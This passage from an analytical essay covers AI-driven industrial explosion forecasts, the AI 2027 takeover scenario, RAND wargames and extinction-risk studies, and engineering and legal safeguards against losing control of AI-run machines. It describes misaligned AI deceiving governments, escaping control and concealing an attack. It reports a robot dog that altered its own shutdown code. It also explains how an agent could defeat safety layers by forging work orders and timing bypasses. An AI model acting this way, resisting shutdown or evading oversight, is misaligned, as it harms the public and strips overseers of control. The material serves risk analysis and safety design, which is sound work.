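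Cotra's and Lee's figures, ten years and fifty, differ largely because they disagree about what happens first. Lee bases his forecast on how quickly human engineers have improved and sold robots, while Cotra expects AI far more capable than those engineers to be doing the work. She also allows that this AI might skip robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and need no mines or chip factories. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might still take decades.

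Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, falls between the two, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be useful evidence for Cotra's view that software is the main obstacle, but it would reveal little about repairs or know-how.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

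If robots could do all the work of making more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Automated factories could then build more automated factories, leading to rapid growth called an industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could roughly double each worker's output, better management could triple the output of whole firms, and office workers who lost their jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these would increase physical production about tenfold. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI became able to manage the work. The gains would end once people were working as efficiently as they can.

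In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories makes the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines, so no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated economy could double it in about one year.

One of their estimates starts with American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to about a year because robots could work day and night and AI might run factories much better than people do. They call the paper a rough research note, and in one passage they expect the first doublings to take "a few years".

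Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a few times. They infer that after one to five doublings of the robot population, robots would be cheap enough for the growth rate to double.

In the third stage, very small machines build almost anything, and their number might double in days or weeks. The evidence for this speed is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. But rats make only more rats, from ready-made food, whereas an industry has to make chips, steel and power stations. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, a version of the paper on LessWrong, argues that energy would set a slower limit if the factories ran on solar power. A solar panel now takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so a solar-powered factory that had to make its own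 panels couldn't double every week without much better technology.

### An economy that doubles every year

Binder estimated the speed of the second stage in more detail, using the US government's input-output tables. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity aluminium smelters buy. Binder combined the tables with records of each industry's equipment and used a technique from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

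A simplified example shows why industry run by robots could grow much faster than a normal economy. Suppose an economy has 100 units of equipment and produces 100 units of goods a year. People consume 80 units, 15 replace worn-out equipment, and 5 become additional equipment. The economy grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. Building more factories wouldn't help much, because there would be nobody to staff them. If robots can staff them, the economy can put everything except the 15 units of replacements into growth. It has 185 units of equipment after one year and doubles in a little over a year.

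With the real tables, Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The doubling time was still well under two years when he allowed for the time it takes to build factories. If people kept half the output for themselves, it was 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they were such a small part of the total.

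Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do every job. He assumes, rather than shows, that AI will be able to, and says that current systems are not close. He thinks growth would be faster than he estimates, because his calculation uses production methods from 2017, which weren't designed for robots.

Jobs that are hard to automate are much less of a problem for growth than for self-sufficiency. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow about 20-fold before it runs short of people. By the same reasoning, Lee's last 1% would allow about 100-fold growth, provided that workers were willing to move to Chile to do the remaining work. But such an economy would still stop if its people died. An industrial explosion could therefore make AI-run industry enormously powerful while leaving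 it dependent on human workers.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story about such an economy. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI persuades the American government in 2028 that it needs new weapons to keep up with China. China's AI makes the same argument to the Chinese government. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and ordinary regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs move there for high pay and build factories, following instructions the AI sends to their phones and smart glasses. Most of the new factories build more factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

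Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would double in size in about a year if they were fully independent of the human economy, and faster while they could buy materials from it. In the story, the AI waits to attack people until 2030, when it no longer needs them.

They support the growth rate by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing roughly 1.5 million tons in total, while the building probably weighs less than a million tons. So a factory can produce more than its own weight in under a year. But Tesla's suppliers make much of what goes into the cars, and a car is easier to make than a factory. The comparison shows how much material a modern plant can process, but it is weak evidence about how fast an entire industry could copy itself.

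Three groups have thus arrived at a doubling time of about a year, but they didn't work independently. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their methods, and *AI 2027* recommends an earlier Forethought report on the subject.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later. The story's dates are therefore earlier than those by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving.

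Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that such stories spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and very few on logistics. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however intelligent the planner is, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being noticed. The second point is weaker against *AI 2027*, in which governments pay for the factories and the public can see them. The first depends on the quantities involved.

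### Thirteen doublings

Suppose companies make 10,000 capable humanoid robots this year, and an AI-run economy would need 100 million a year. Production would have to grow 10,000-fold, which is slightly more than 13 doublings. That would take about 13 years if production doubled once a year, or under seven if it doubled twice a year.

| Robots made per year | Time at one doubling a year | Time at two doublings a year |
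|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 500,000 | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 500,000 to 10 million | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

The first row ends at 500,000 because making roughly that many humanoids would take the world's entire present output of some types of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares the parts in a humanoid with the number of each part that factories now produce. Reducers are the tightest limit, while cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. Making 100 million robots a year would take about 200 times the current output of those types of reducers.

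Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand for robots surged, since the gears don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do. Better hands would make the shortage worse, because every extra joint needs its own motor and usually its own gears. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. A robot that met Brooks's objection could therefore be much harder to mass-produce.

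They also estimated total humanoid production, assuming that demand surged at the end of 2027 and that people, not superintelligent AI, managed the expansion. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. From their estimate of roughly 16,000 in 2025, the lower range implies 1.3 to 1.5 doublings a year, and 10 million implies about 1.9. The faster column in the table is therefore ambitious but not absurd, at least for the first ten doublings.

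*AI 2027* forecasts much faster growth. It has production reaching a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year, which would take more than three doublings a year from the same starting point. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent AI directs the work and that the robots aren't all humanoids. But the comparison shows how much of the speed in *AI 2027* comes from superintelligence rather than from anything manufacturers have done before. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about one and a half doublings.

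The last few doublings are harder to judge. A hundred million robots a year is close to the number of motor vehicles the world makes now, and a humanoid needs much less metal than a car. *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a set of rough estimates, suggests that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in under five years. Robots could also help to build the later factories, and Denain and Rivière's figures don't include that help. But robot production would compete with cars, houses and weapons for steel, copper and factory space, and prices would rise. Binder expects this at the start of the boom, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

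The robots themselves wouldn't need much energy. If 200 million of them each used 500 watts continuously, they would need 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's average electricity use. The mines, smelters, chip factories and data centres behind them would need far more. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot production could therefore double every year for some time while the rest of the economy grew much more slowly, but shortages of power and materials would eventually limit it. Binder doesn't expect minerals to run out, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil would run short, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

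Permits could cause a longer delay than any of these. A new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China, but usually two years or more in the West. If new factories added two years to each doubling, 13 doublings would take more than 26 years. Companies can avoid this by starting several rounds of factories at once, but only if they are confident that buyers will want the robots and governments will approve the sites.

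Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion without stopping it, because a country that allowed one would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Davidson and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage. One obvious advantage is that they can approve a factory over local objections. But every new mine, power line and factory needs land that some government controls, and all of these are hard to hide. For at least the first several doublings, people could see an AI-run industry growing and refuse to connect it to the grid. In *AI 2027*, people also have this power, but they choose to waive the rules.

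## How bad could a loss of physical control become?

If people let AI-run industry grow until they could no longer refuse it land or electricity, they could lose much more than a port or a pumping station. This section considers four outcomes separately, because evidence that one could happen may be only weak evidence for a worse one.

| Outcome | What people could still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
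| Costly but temporary failure | Stop the system, repair it and restart it | A blackout that ends when crews close the breakers by hand |
| Lasting loss of one sector or region | Contain the loss, using everything they still control | An AI that runs one country's grid and that nobody can remove |
| Permanent disempowerment | Go on living, perhaps comfortably, without deciding anything important | An AI-run world economy that ignores what people want |
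| Extinction | Nothing | Automated factories that destroy the farmland and water everyone needs |

The table ranks outcomes by how much control people lose, not by how many die.

### What makes a temporary failure last

Staff at a pumping station can end a failure by switching off the equipment, but no country has a single switch for all its machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that explored what a government might do instead. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025. About 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers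 were AI agents under nobody's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In every run, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines, but they thought the US government would be bad at it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first, and they would have needed help from the companies that made the machines, some of them foreign. The best response also depended on the cause. Participants wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if AI agents had escaped. A government that guessed wrong about the cause could therefore waste the first week, when containment would probably be easiest.

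Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This is weak evidence, because the designers of the exercise decided how far the agents would spread, and about two-thirds of the participants were analysts rather than current or former officials. The exercise is more informative about preparation, because a government without a list of what to unplug would have the same problem with human attackers.

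### A world divided between people and AI

If containment failed in one country, the others might still keep control. In the comments under Christiano's 2019 essay, Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems and their robot armies have taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army still obey people, and both kinds of state survive. For this to happen, several centres of power would have to be closely matched, and AI would have to take over some of them before the rest had solved alignment. Shulman didn't expect this. He thought people would more likely end up either with AI they could keep improving or with almost no control over the future.

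One of Christiano's replies makes partial losses seem more likely, though he didn't comment on the patchwork itself. He thought that people who failed to solve alignment fully would typically still solve enough of it to avoid the most obvious failures and to build AI that defended them from other AI. He expected this protection to break down eventually, though quite late. He also warned against treating human unity as a solution when it might only delay the problem.

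A divided world might not last if the two kinds of state grew at different speeds. Binder's doubling times are about a year for a fully automated economy and 20 months for one that gives people half its output. At those rates, the first would grow to about 1,000 times its original size in ten years, and the second to 64 times. If they had started out equal, the AI-run state would then be 16 times as large as its neighbour. It might also have used up most of its own land and minerals, and want its neighbour's.

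The larger side wouldn't necessarily win, though. Some small countries with nuclear weapons survive beside much stronger rivals because an attacker would suffer too much damage in return. A human-run Japan might deter an attack in the same way, as long as its own AI stayed loyal and could keep intruders out of its weapons systems.

Losing control of a whole sector would be harder to contain than losing control of a country. Japan could manage without American electricity, but its hospitals couldn't run for long without power from Japan's own grid. People who lost control of their grid would have to build another one beside it, and the AI running the old grid could hinder them by cutting power to the factories that made the parts.

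### Survival without control

People could also lose control everywhere and survive. The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* reports on a panel where four RAND researchers disagreed about how serious a threat AI was. Two, Welburn and Kalra, didn't think it was currently an irreversible threat, and Kalra said humans are "an incredibly resilient species". The other two, Boudreaux and Alstott, thought AI did threaten humanity's future, and said it could be catastrophic without causing extinction.

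Resilience is a good reason to expect people to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stay in charge. Many conquered peoples have survived for centuries under rulers they couldn't remove. Those rulers eventually lost power because they died, quarrelled among themselves or depended on their subjects' work. An AI that could copy itself and run its own industry wouldn't have to die or depend on anyone, so its rule might last much longer than any human empire has.

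AI rule would not necessarily be permanent. Several AI systems could come into conflict as easily as human rulers do, and one side might ally with people. Nobody has evidence about how stable AI rule would be over centuries, so calling it "permanent" can only mean that people would have no known way to end it.

Some people might not mind this outcome if everyone lived well. But they would live well only as long as the AI systems kept providing for them, and they would have no way to object if the systems stopped.

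### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most direct attempt to work out whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's study of hijacked robots, explains the project in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

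They didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as success. They then considered how an AI might use three familiar dangers:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens.** The team considered this a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
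- **Changes to the climate.** People could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. The team thought that an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable only by secretly organising the production of much stronger greenhouse gases on an enormous scale.

Vermeer argues that it would be hard to kill everyone. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species.

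This total would be less reassuring if the survivors were spread evenly. With one survivor in every 10,000 people, a city of a million would have 100 left, and most villages would have none. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe can end the species without killing everyone, if the survivors can't support themselves or have children. But many survivors would probably belong to remote communities that had avoided the disease and already knew how to feed themselves, so Vermeer's conclusion still seems reasonable.

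The team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people, since it would have to continue the attack after society had collapsed.

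The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four capabilities. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging to carry out". But he doesn't rule out extinction, because he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the result as a low present risk of extinction, but a risk of considerable devastation if people gave AI a destructive goal, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

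Vermeer opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that would help whatever causes the danger, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons and watching more carefully for pandemics.

Human extinction may not require an AI that aims to cause it, although Vermeer's team included that objective on its list. In Critch's story, automated companies use up what people need to live, though none of them is trying to kill anyone. Vermeer's team studied deliberate attacks, so its finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident doesn't cover this case. Extinction of this kind would require a huge industry that people had been unable to stop for years.

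### Does an AI in control need to hurry?

A month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND tested the wrong step by asking whether an AI could kill everyone while people still control their governments, armies and factories, roughly as they do today. The Observatory expects an AI to take control first, after which it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

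Taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people.

The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had been invading for four days and could occupy the country. Britain didn't surrender in 1940 and 1941, even though bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians, about seven times the share of the population killed in the Dutch example. An AI that wanted to rule by force would need something like an occupying army, or people willing to act as one. The Dutch got their country back five years later because other countries were still free to help them.

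The Observatory's point about time is stronger. Suppose an AI in control of the world made it so hard to raise children that each generation was half the size of the last. The population would fall from 8.2 billion to below 4,000 in 21 generations, or about 630 years, even if the AI never attacked anyone. An isolated village could not save the species by waiting for the danger to pass.

But people would also have those 630 years to regain control. If they had even a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that they would fail every year would be 0.99⁶³⁰, or about 0.2%. A slow AI would need almost perfectly secure control. The Observatory's argument therefore depends on the premise that people couldn't recover, which has the least evidence of the four.

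Extinction might also take much less time. *Nice-ish Smooth Takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years after a gradual transition to superintelligence, even if the superintelligence were somewhat kind. This guess includes ambiguous cases, such as people who move into computers without clearly agreeing to it.

Several of the obstacles RAND describes would be much smaller for an AI that already controlled the world. The AI wouldn't have to hide a chemical industry from inspectors, it could search for isolated communities as often as it liked, and it would have time to build the robots it needed to do without people. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective would be no easier to meet. One reader objected that the Observatory gives no concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone, and correctly noted that controlling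 the world wouldn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier.

RAND makes a good case that a sudden attack by an AI that still had to hide from people would probably leave survivors, at least if the AI used one of the three methods. The Observatory is right that this doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction, but it assumes an AI would have lasting control without showing how it would get it. The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligent AI would limit itself to three methods. That is a fair criticism of any firm conclusion that people would survive, but a method nobody has thought of isn't evidence that they wouldn't. The Observatory admits that calculations can do little to prove or disprove its own scenario.

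### Why the probabilities are judgements

Many people first learned in September 2026 that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and doubts that such figures help policymakers much.

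These figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and a catastrophe may leave survivors. A constant 10% risk every ten years would give a cumulative risk of about 54% by 2100, far above the forecasters' range. Few people expect the risk to stay constant, but two forecasters who both answer "10%" may disagree a great deal if they have different periods in mind.

Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction caused by AI by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, so each figure reflects how convincing somebody finds a chain of arguments. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that analysts can't even list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. Doctors who test a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know to look for liver damage. Analysts may also assume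 that nothing could be worse than the worst event so far, which the paper calls the "Lucretius problem".

One proposal is to separate imagining disasters from judging them. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost. The first group combines the estimates, publishes them and writes another story. The idea comes partly from an American insurance programme that asks companies to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack at a specified place and time.

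In the simplest version of their mathematics, disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size, so that:

**expected loss per year = expected number of disasters per year × average loss per disaster**

Suppose underwriters judge that a fault in shared grid software has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $400 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the simultaneous failure of many ports has a 1 in 50 chance each year and would cost $50 billion, it adds $1 billion a year. An analyst who counted only past disasters would put both expected losses at zero.

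Keeping the two groups apart is sensible, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is a poor judge of its likelihood. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect their method to curb both exaggerated fear and complacency.

The method is least useful for extinction. Stix and colleagues valued everything lost in extinction at $543.5 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected loss is about $54 billion a year, 18 times that of the grid and port failures combined. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5.4 trillion a year. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which is the probability underwriters have the least basis for choosing. Carpenter and colleagues' model also requires the average loss to be finite, so it can't include the view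 that losing all future generations would be infinitely bad.

The Robot Insurgency exercise avoids this difficulty because it tests what people would do if an event happened, without estimating how likely the event is. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) suggests assessing AI risk with three indicators taken from models of populations and ecosystems. Analysts could in principle track these indicators without listing every possible disaster, but they would still have to judge what level was dangerous.

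Underwriters can learn from smaller disasters. If they expect a port failure to cost $50 billion and the first one costs $200 billion, they can raise their estimate for the next. People elsewhere could learn even from the lasting loss of one region, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction.

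## Are ordinary engineering safeguards enough?

One view is that ordinary engineering can already deal with an AI agent, because the agent is just another unreliable controller. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and engineers learned how to prevent this by studying the wreckage. Engineers now use similar methods to protect refineries, presses and power stations, and the best of these methods work even when the controller is badly wrong.

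### One pressure vessel, several layers

Suppose an AI agent runs a gas burner that heats water in a steel vessel. The agent normally keeps the steam at 6 bar, about six times atmospheric pressure, and the vessel can safely hold 10 bar.

The relief valve on top of the vessel is a metal disc that a spring presses down over a hole. If the hole has an area of 5 square centimetres, steam at 10 bar pushes up on the disc with a force of 1,000,000 pascals × 0.0005 square metres = 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person. An engineer sets the spring to push down with the same force. Above 10 bar, the steam lifts the disc and escapes until the pressure falls.

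A boiler's safety valve does not depend on software. Its disc would still lift if the AI agent running the boiler misread the pressure, showed the staff a false figure or deliberately held the burner at full power. But the valve works only if its opening is big enough to release steam as fast as the burner makes it, and if nobody has shut the valve off or let it rust in place. It also protects only against excess pressure.

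Plants usually add a trip, which acts earlier. When a separate sensor detects pressure above 8 bar, a separate circuit cuts off the gas whatever the agent commands. An interlock blocks an action that could cause trouble, such as lighting the burner when the vessel has too little water. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* explains that an interlock releases by itself once conditions are safe, but a trip normally shouldn't. After a trip, someone has to find out what went wrong before restarting the plant.

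Engineers decide how much each safety function has to reduce the risk, and choose equipment that can keep doing so throughout its working life, a process that Easton describes in *Safety Integrity Verification and Validation of a High Integrity Pressure Protection System*. Suppose the pressure passes 8 bar once every ten years, and the trip and the valve each fail once in every 100 times they are needed:

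**dangerous events per year × chance the trip fails × chance the valve fails = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001**

The vessel would exceed its safe limit about once in 100,000 years, even though its controller makes a dangerous mistake every decade.

The risk still depends partly on the controller. Companies install control systems mainly for economic reasons, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*. An agent might find it profitable to run the vessel just below 8 bar. If the pressure then exceeded the limit once a year, the risk would rise tenfold, even with the safety equipment unchanged. Designers therefore have to check that a new controller won't trigger the protection more often than they assumed.

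### Other safeguards and their costs

Some limits are built into the machine. A motor too weak to crush a hand can't crush one, whatever software controls it. The water utility could similarly protect its fire reserve by fitting the town's supply pipe a metre above the bottom of the tank and connecting only a separate fire main below it. No pumping schedule could then use up the reserve. But as Wiener warned, such limits protect only against dangers that someone has recognised.

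Engineers can also keep a plant's controls off outside networks, fit emergency stops and train staff to run the plant by hand. They can approve new software in stages, first in a simulator, then on spare equipment, then on one real machine.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence that people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valves and trips | Regular testing, and lost production when a trip acts needlessly | British inspectors check them at major-hazard sites |
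| Mechanical limits | Slower or weaker machines | Common on robots that work beside people |
| Network separation | More site visits and slower repairs | Patchy, because some new devices may need an internet connection |
| Emergency stops | Small | European law has required them on most machines for decades |
| Manual operation | Wages and time for practice | Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015 and 2016 |
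| Staged approval | Delay | Common, but CrowdStrike sent its faulty 2024 update to millions of computers at once |

The evidence is best for trips and similar systems. In its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects major-hazard sites to show which layer of protection performs each safety function and to compare older control systems with the current standard. HSE's specialist inspectors use the same standard. These rules apply to sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, so they don't cover most pumping stations.

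### Failures that someone chooses

The calculation for the vessel multiplies the chances of failure together, which is correct only if the failures are independent. A spring wears out whether or not the trip is working, but an intelligent opponent could make one safeguard fail while another is already out. For example, an agent that knew the relief valve was out of service on Tuesday could send a contractor a work order to bypass the trip that morning. Both safeguards would then be out at the same time, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

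Deliberately caused failures could also exceed the relief valve's capacity. Engineers normally size the valve for the worst single cause of excess pressure, because two unrelated causes rarely occur together. An agent that controlled both the burner and a steam line from the next building could use them to raise the pressure at the same time.

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which were meant to shut the plant down if its ordinary controls failed. Someone had left the key switch that blocks reprogramming in the position that allows it. The attackers then made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down safely. No AI was involved, but the case shows that an intruder can reach even a separate safety system if it runs on software, which is a good reason to keep some safeguards that don't depend on it.

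Plants can make deliberate failures harder to cause by locking open the shut-off valve below a relief valve, or by fitting two relief valves so that one is always in service. These precautions already exist to guard against human carelessness. If an AI could forge a work order, the person with the key would also need a way to check who sent it.

### Separation that lets the engineers in

An air gap, the strictest form of network separation, leaves a computer with no connection to outside networks. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, notes that the ways air gaps fail are fairly well known. Someone may carry in malware on a USB drive, and a computer's parts can act as a weak radio that leaks data. But when it was written, nobody had shown how to take over an isolated computer from outside without touching it, so the essay predicts that AI would rely on tricking people.

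The harder problem is that a modern plant may not have an air gap. Manufacturers log in remotely to diagnose faults and install updates, and some industrial devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns of both. It advises plants to send data out to an AI system without giving the system standing access to their network.

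This separation causes few problems if the AI only predicts when a generator will need a new bearing. It doesn't work for an agent that runs the pumps, because the agent has to send commands into the plant. A plant that lets an outside AI control its equipment directly therefore has to give up the strongest form of separation.

A software update can also compromise a robot. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make wireless hijacking harder, but if every robot charges overnight, a bad update could still reach the whole fleet by morning. Sending each update first to 1% of a fleet of 10,000 would limit an immediate fault to 100 robots. A short trial wouldn't catch a fault that takes months to appear, or software that behaves well until the trial ends.

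### When stopping is the danger

A trip puts a plant into a safe state, which usually means shutting it down. That protects a pressure vessel, but a town can't manage for long without water. An attacker who can't burst a single vessel might still do great harm by tripping many plants at once.

Some machines also need somewhere safe to stop. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a failing drone should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, and then go to a safe area to await repair.

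Essential services therefore need a way to keep running without the AI. CISA recommends a fallback to manual operation or traditional automation. The pumping station, for example, could keep its old computer, which follows a fixed rule. The utility would pay more for electricity, but the town would have water and no one would need to be at every station all night. The port with no crane drivers has no simple rule to fall back on, because stacking containers requires continual planning.

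CISA also wants staff to learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own hearing. These checks defend against false readings like the ones Stuxnet showed plant operators.

### Official advice for plants

The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because such models can be unreliable and invent plausible falsehoods. They also want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions.

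In the same guidance, CISA warns that when AI influences controls directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. This is Wiener's argument about speed, and it is a reason to doubt that human involvement will be enough. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance, so that the plant returns to its non-AI controls if the AI's performance falls too low. CISA also expects AI to increase the risk of cascading failures by coupling actions more tightly, as Perrow would have predicted.

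Following the guidance costs money for testing, training and extra equipment, and it gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. The guidance is voluntary, so its publication doesn't show that plants follow it. BP and several security companies contributed to it, which suggests that some large firms take the subject seriously. CISA notes that current technical standards for AI are written mostly for office computing.

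### European law for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Several of its requirements bear directly on loss of control, in the text that the Council of the European Union published:

- A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.
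- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, where the risks call for it.
- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

Palisade's robot dog, which sometimes changed the code behind its own shutdown button, would fail the last of these. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them.

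For most machines, the manufacturer can do much of the checking itself. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories, including safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. This adds cost and delay, but it prevents manufacturers from declaring these components safe on their own.

In July 2026, the EU changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act, its main law on AI. Lawmakers thought that applying both laws to the same machine might create overlaps, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) requires the European Commission to add requirements that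 reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself takes effect.

The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety function. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only automate a task or improve performance do not qualify. AI inside the vessel's trip would therefore face the stricter rules, while the agent that runs the burner to save gas might not. Exempting the agent would be sensible if the trip is independent of it, but would otherwise leave a serious gap.

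The Machinery Regulation governs the machines that companies sell. It doesn't require a port to keep crane drivers, and it excludes weapons and most road vehicles.

### Machines and agents that can do less

Vermeer and colleagues propose a pyramid of safeguards against people or AI hijacking robots in large numbers, with safe design at the bottom, security against hacking and tampering in the middle, and law at the top. They prefer specialised robots to general-purpose ones, and want manufacturers to justify every ability the job doesn't require. A cleaning robot doesn't need arms, and a robot that cares for old people could have a weaker grip. Leaving out the computing power to run a large AI model would also make a robot less useful to a hijacker.

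This approach has the same strength as the relief valve, because a software update can't add an arm. But a hospital might need three specialised robots instead of one general robot. Vermeer and colleagues admit that most, if not all, broad restrictions on robots' abilities would harm economic competitiveness. Bans would also be hard to enforce, since a manufacturer could satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors might have millions of robots to check. Vermeer and colleagues' list includes banning artificial general intelligence from the controllers of mobile robots, but they present the items as examples that would need more work.

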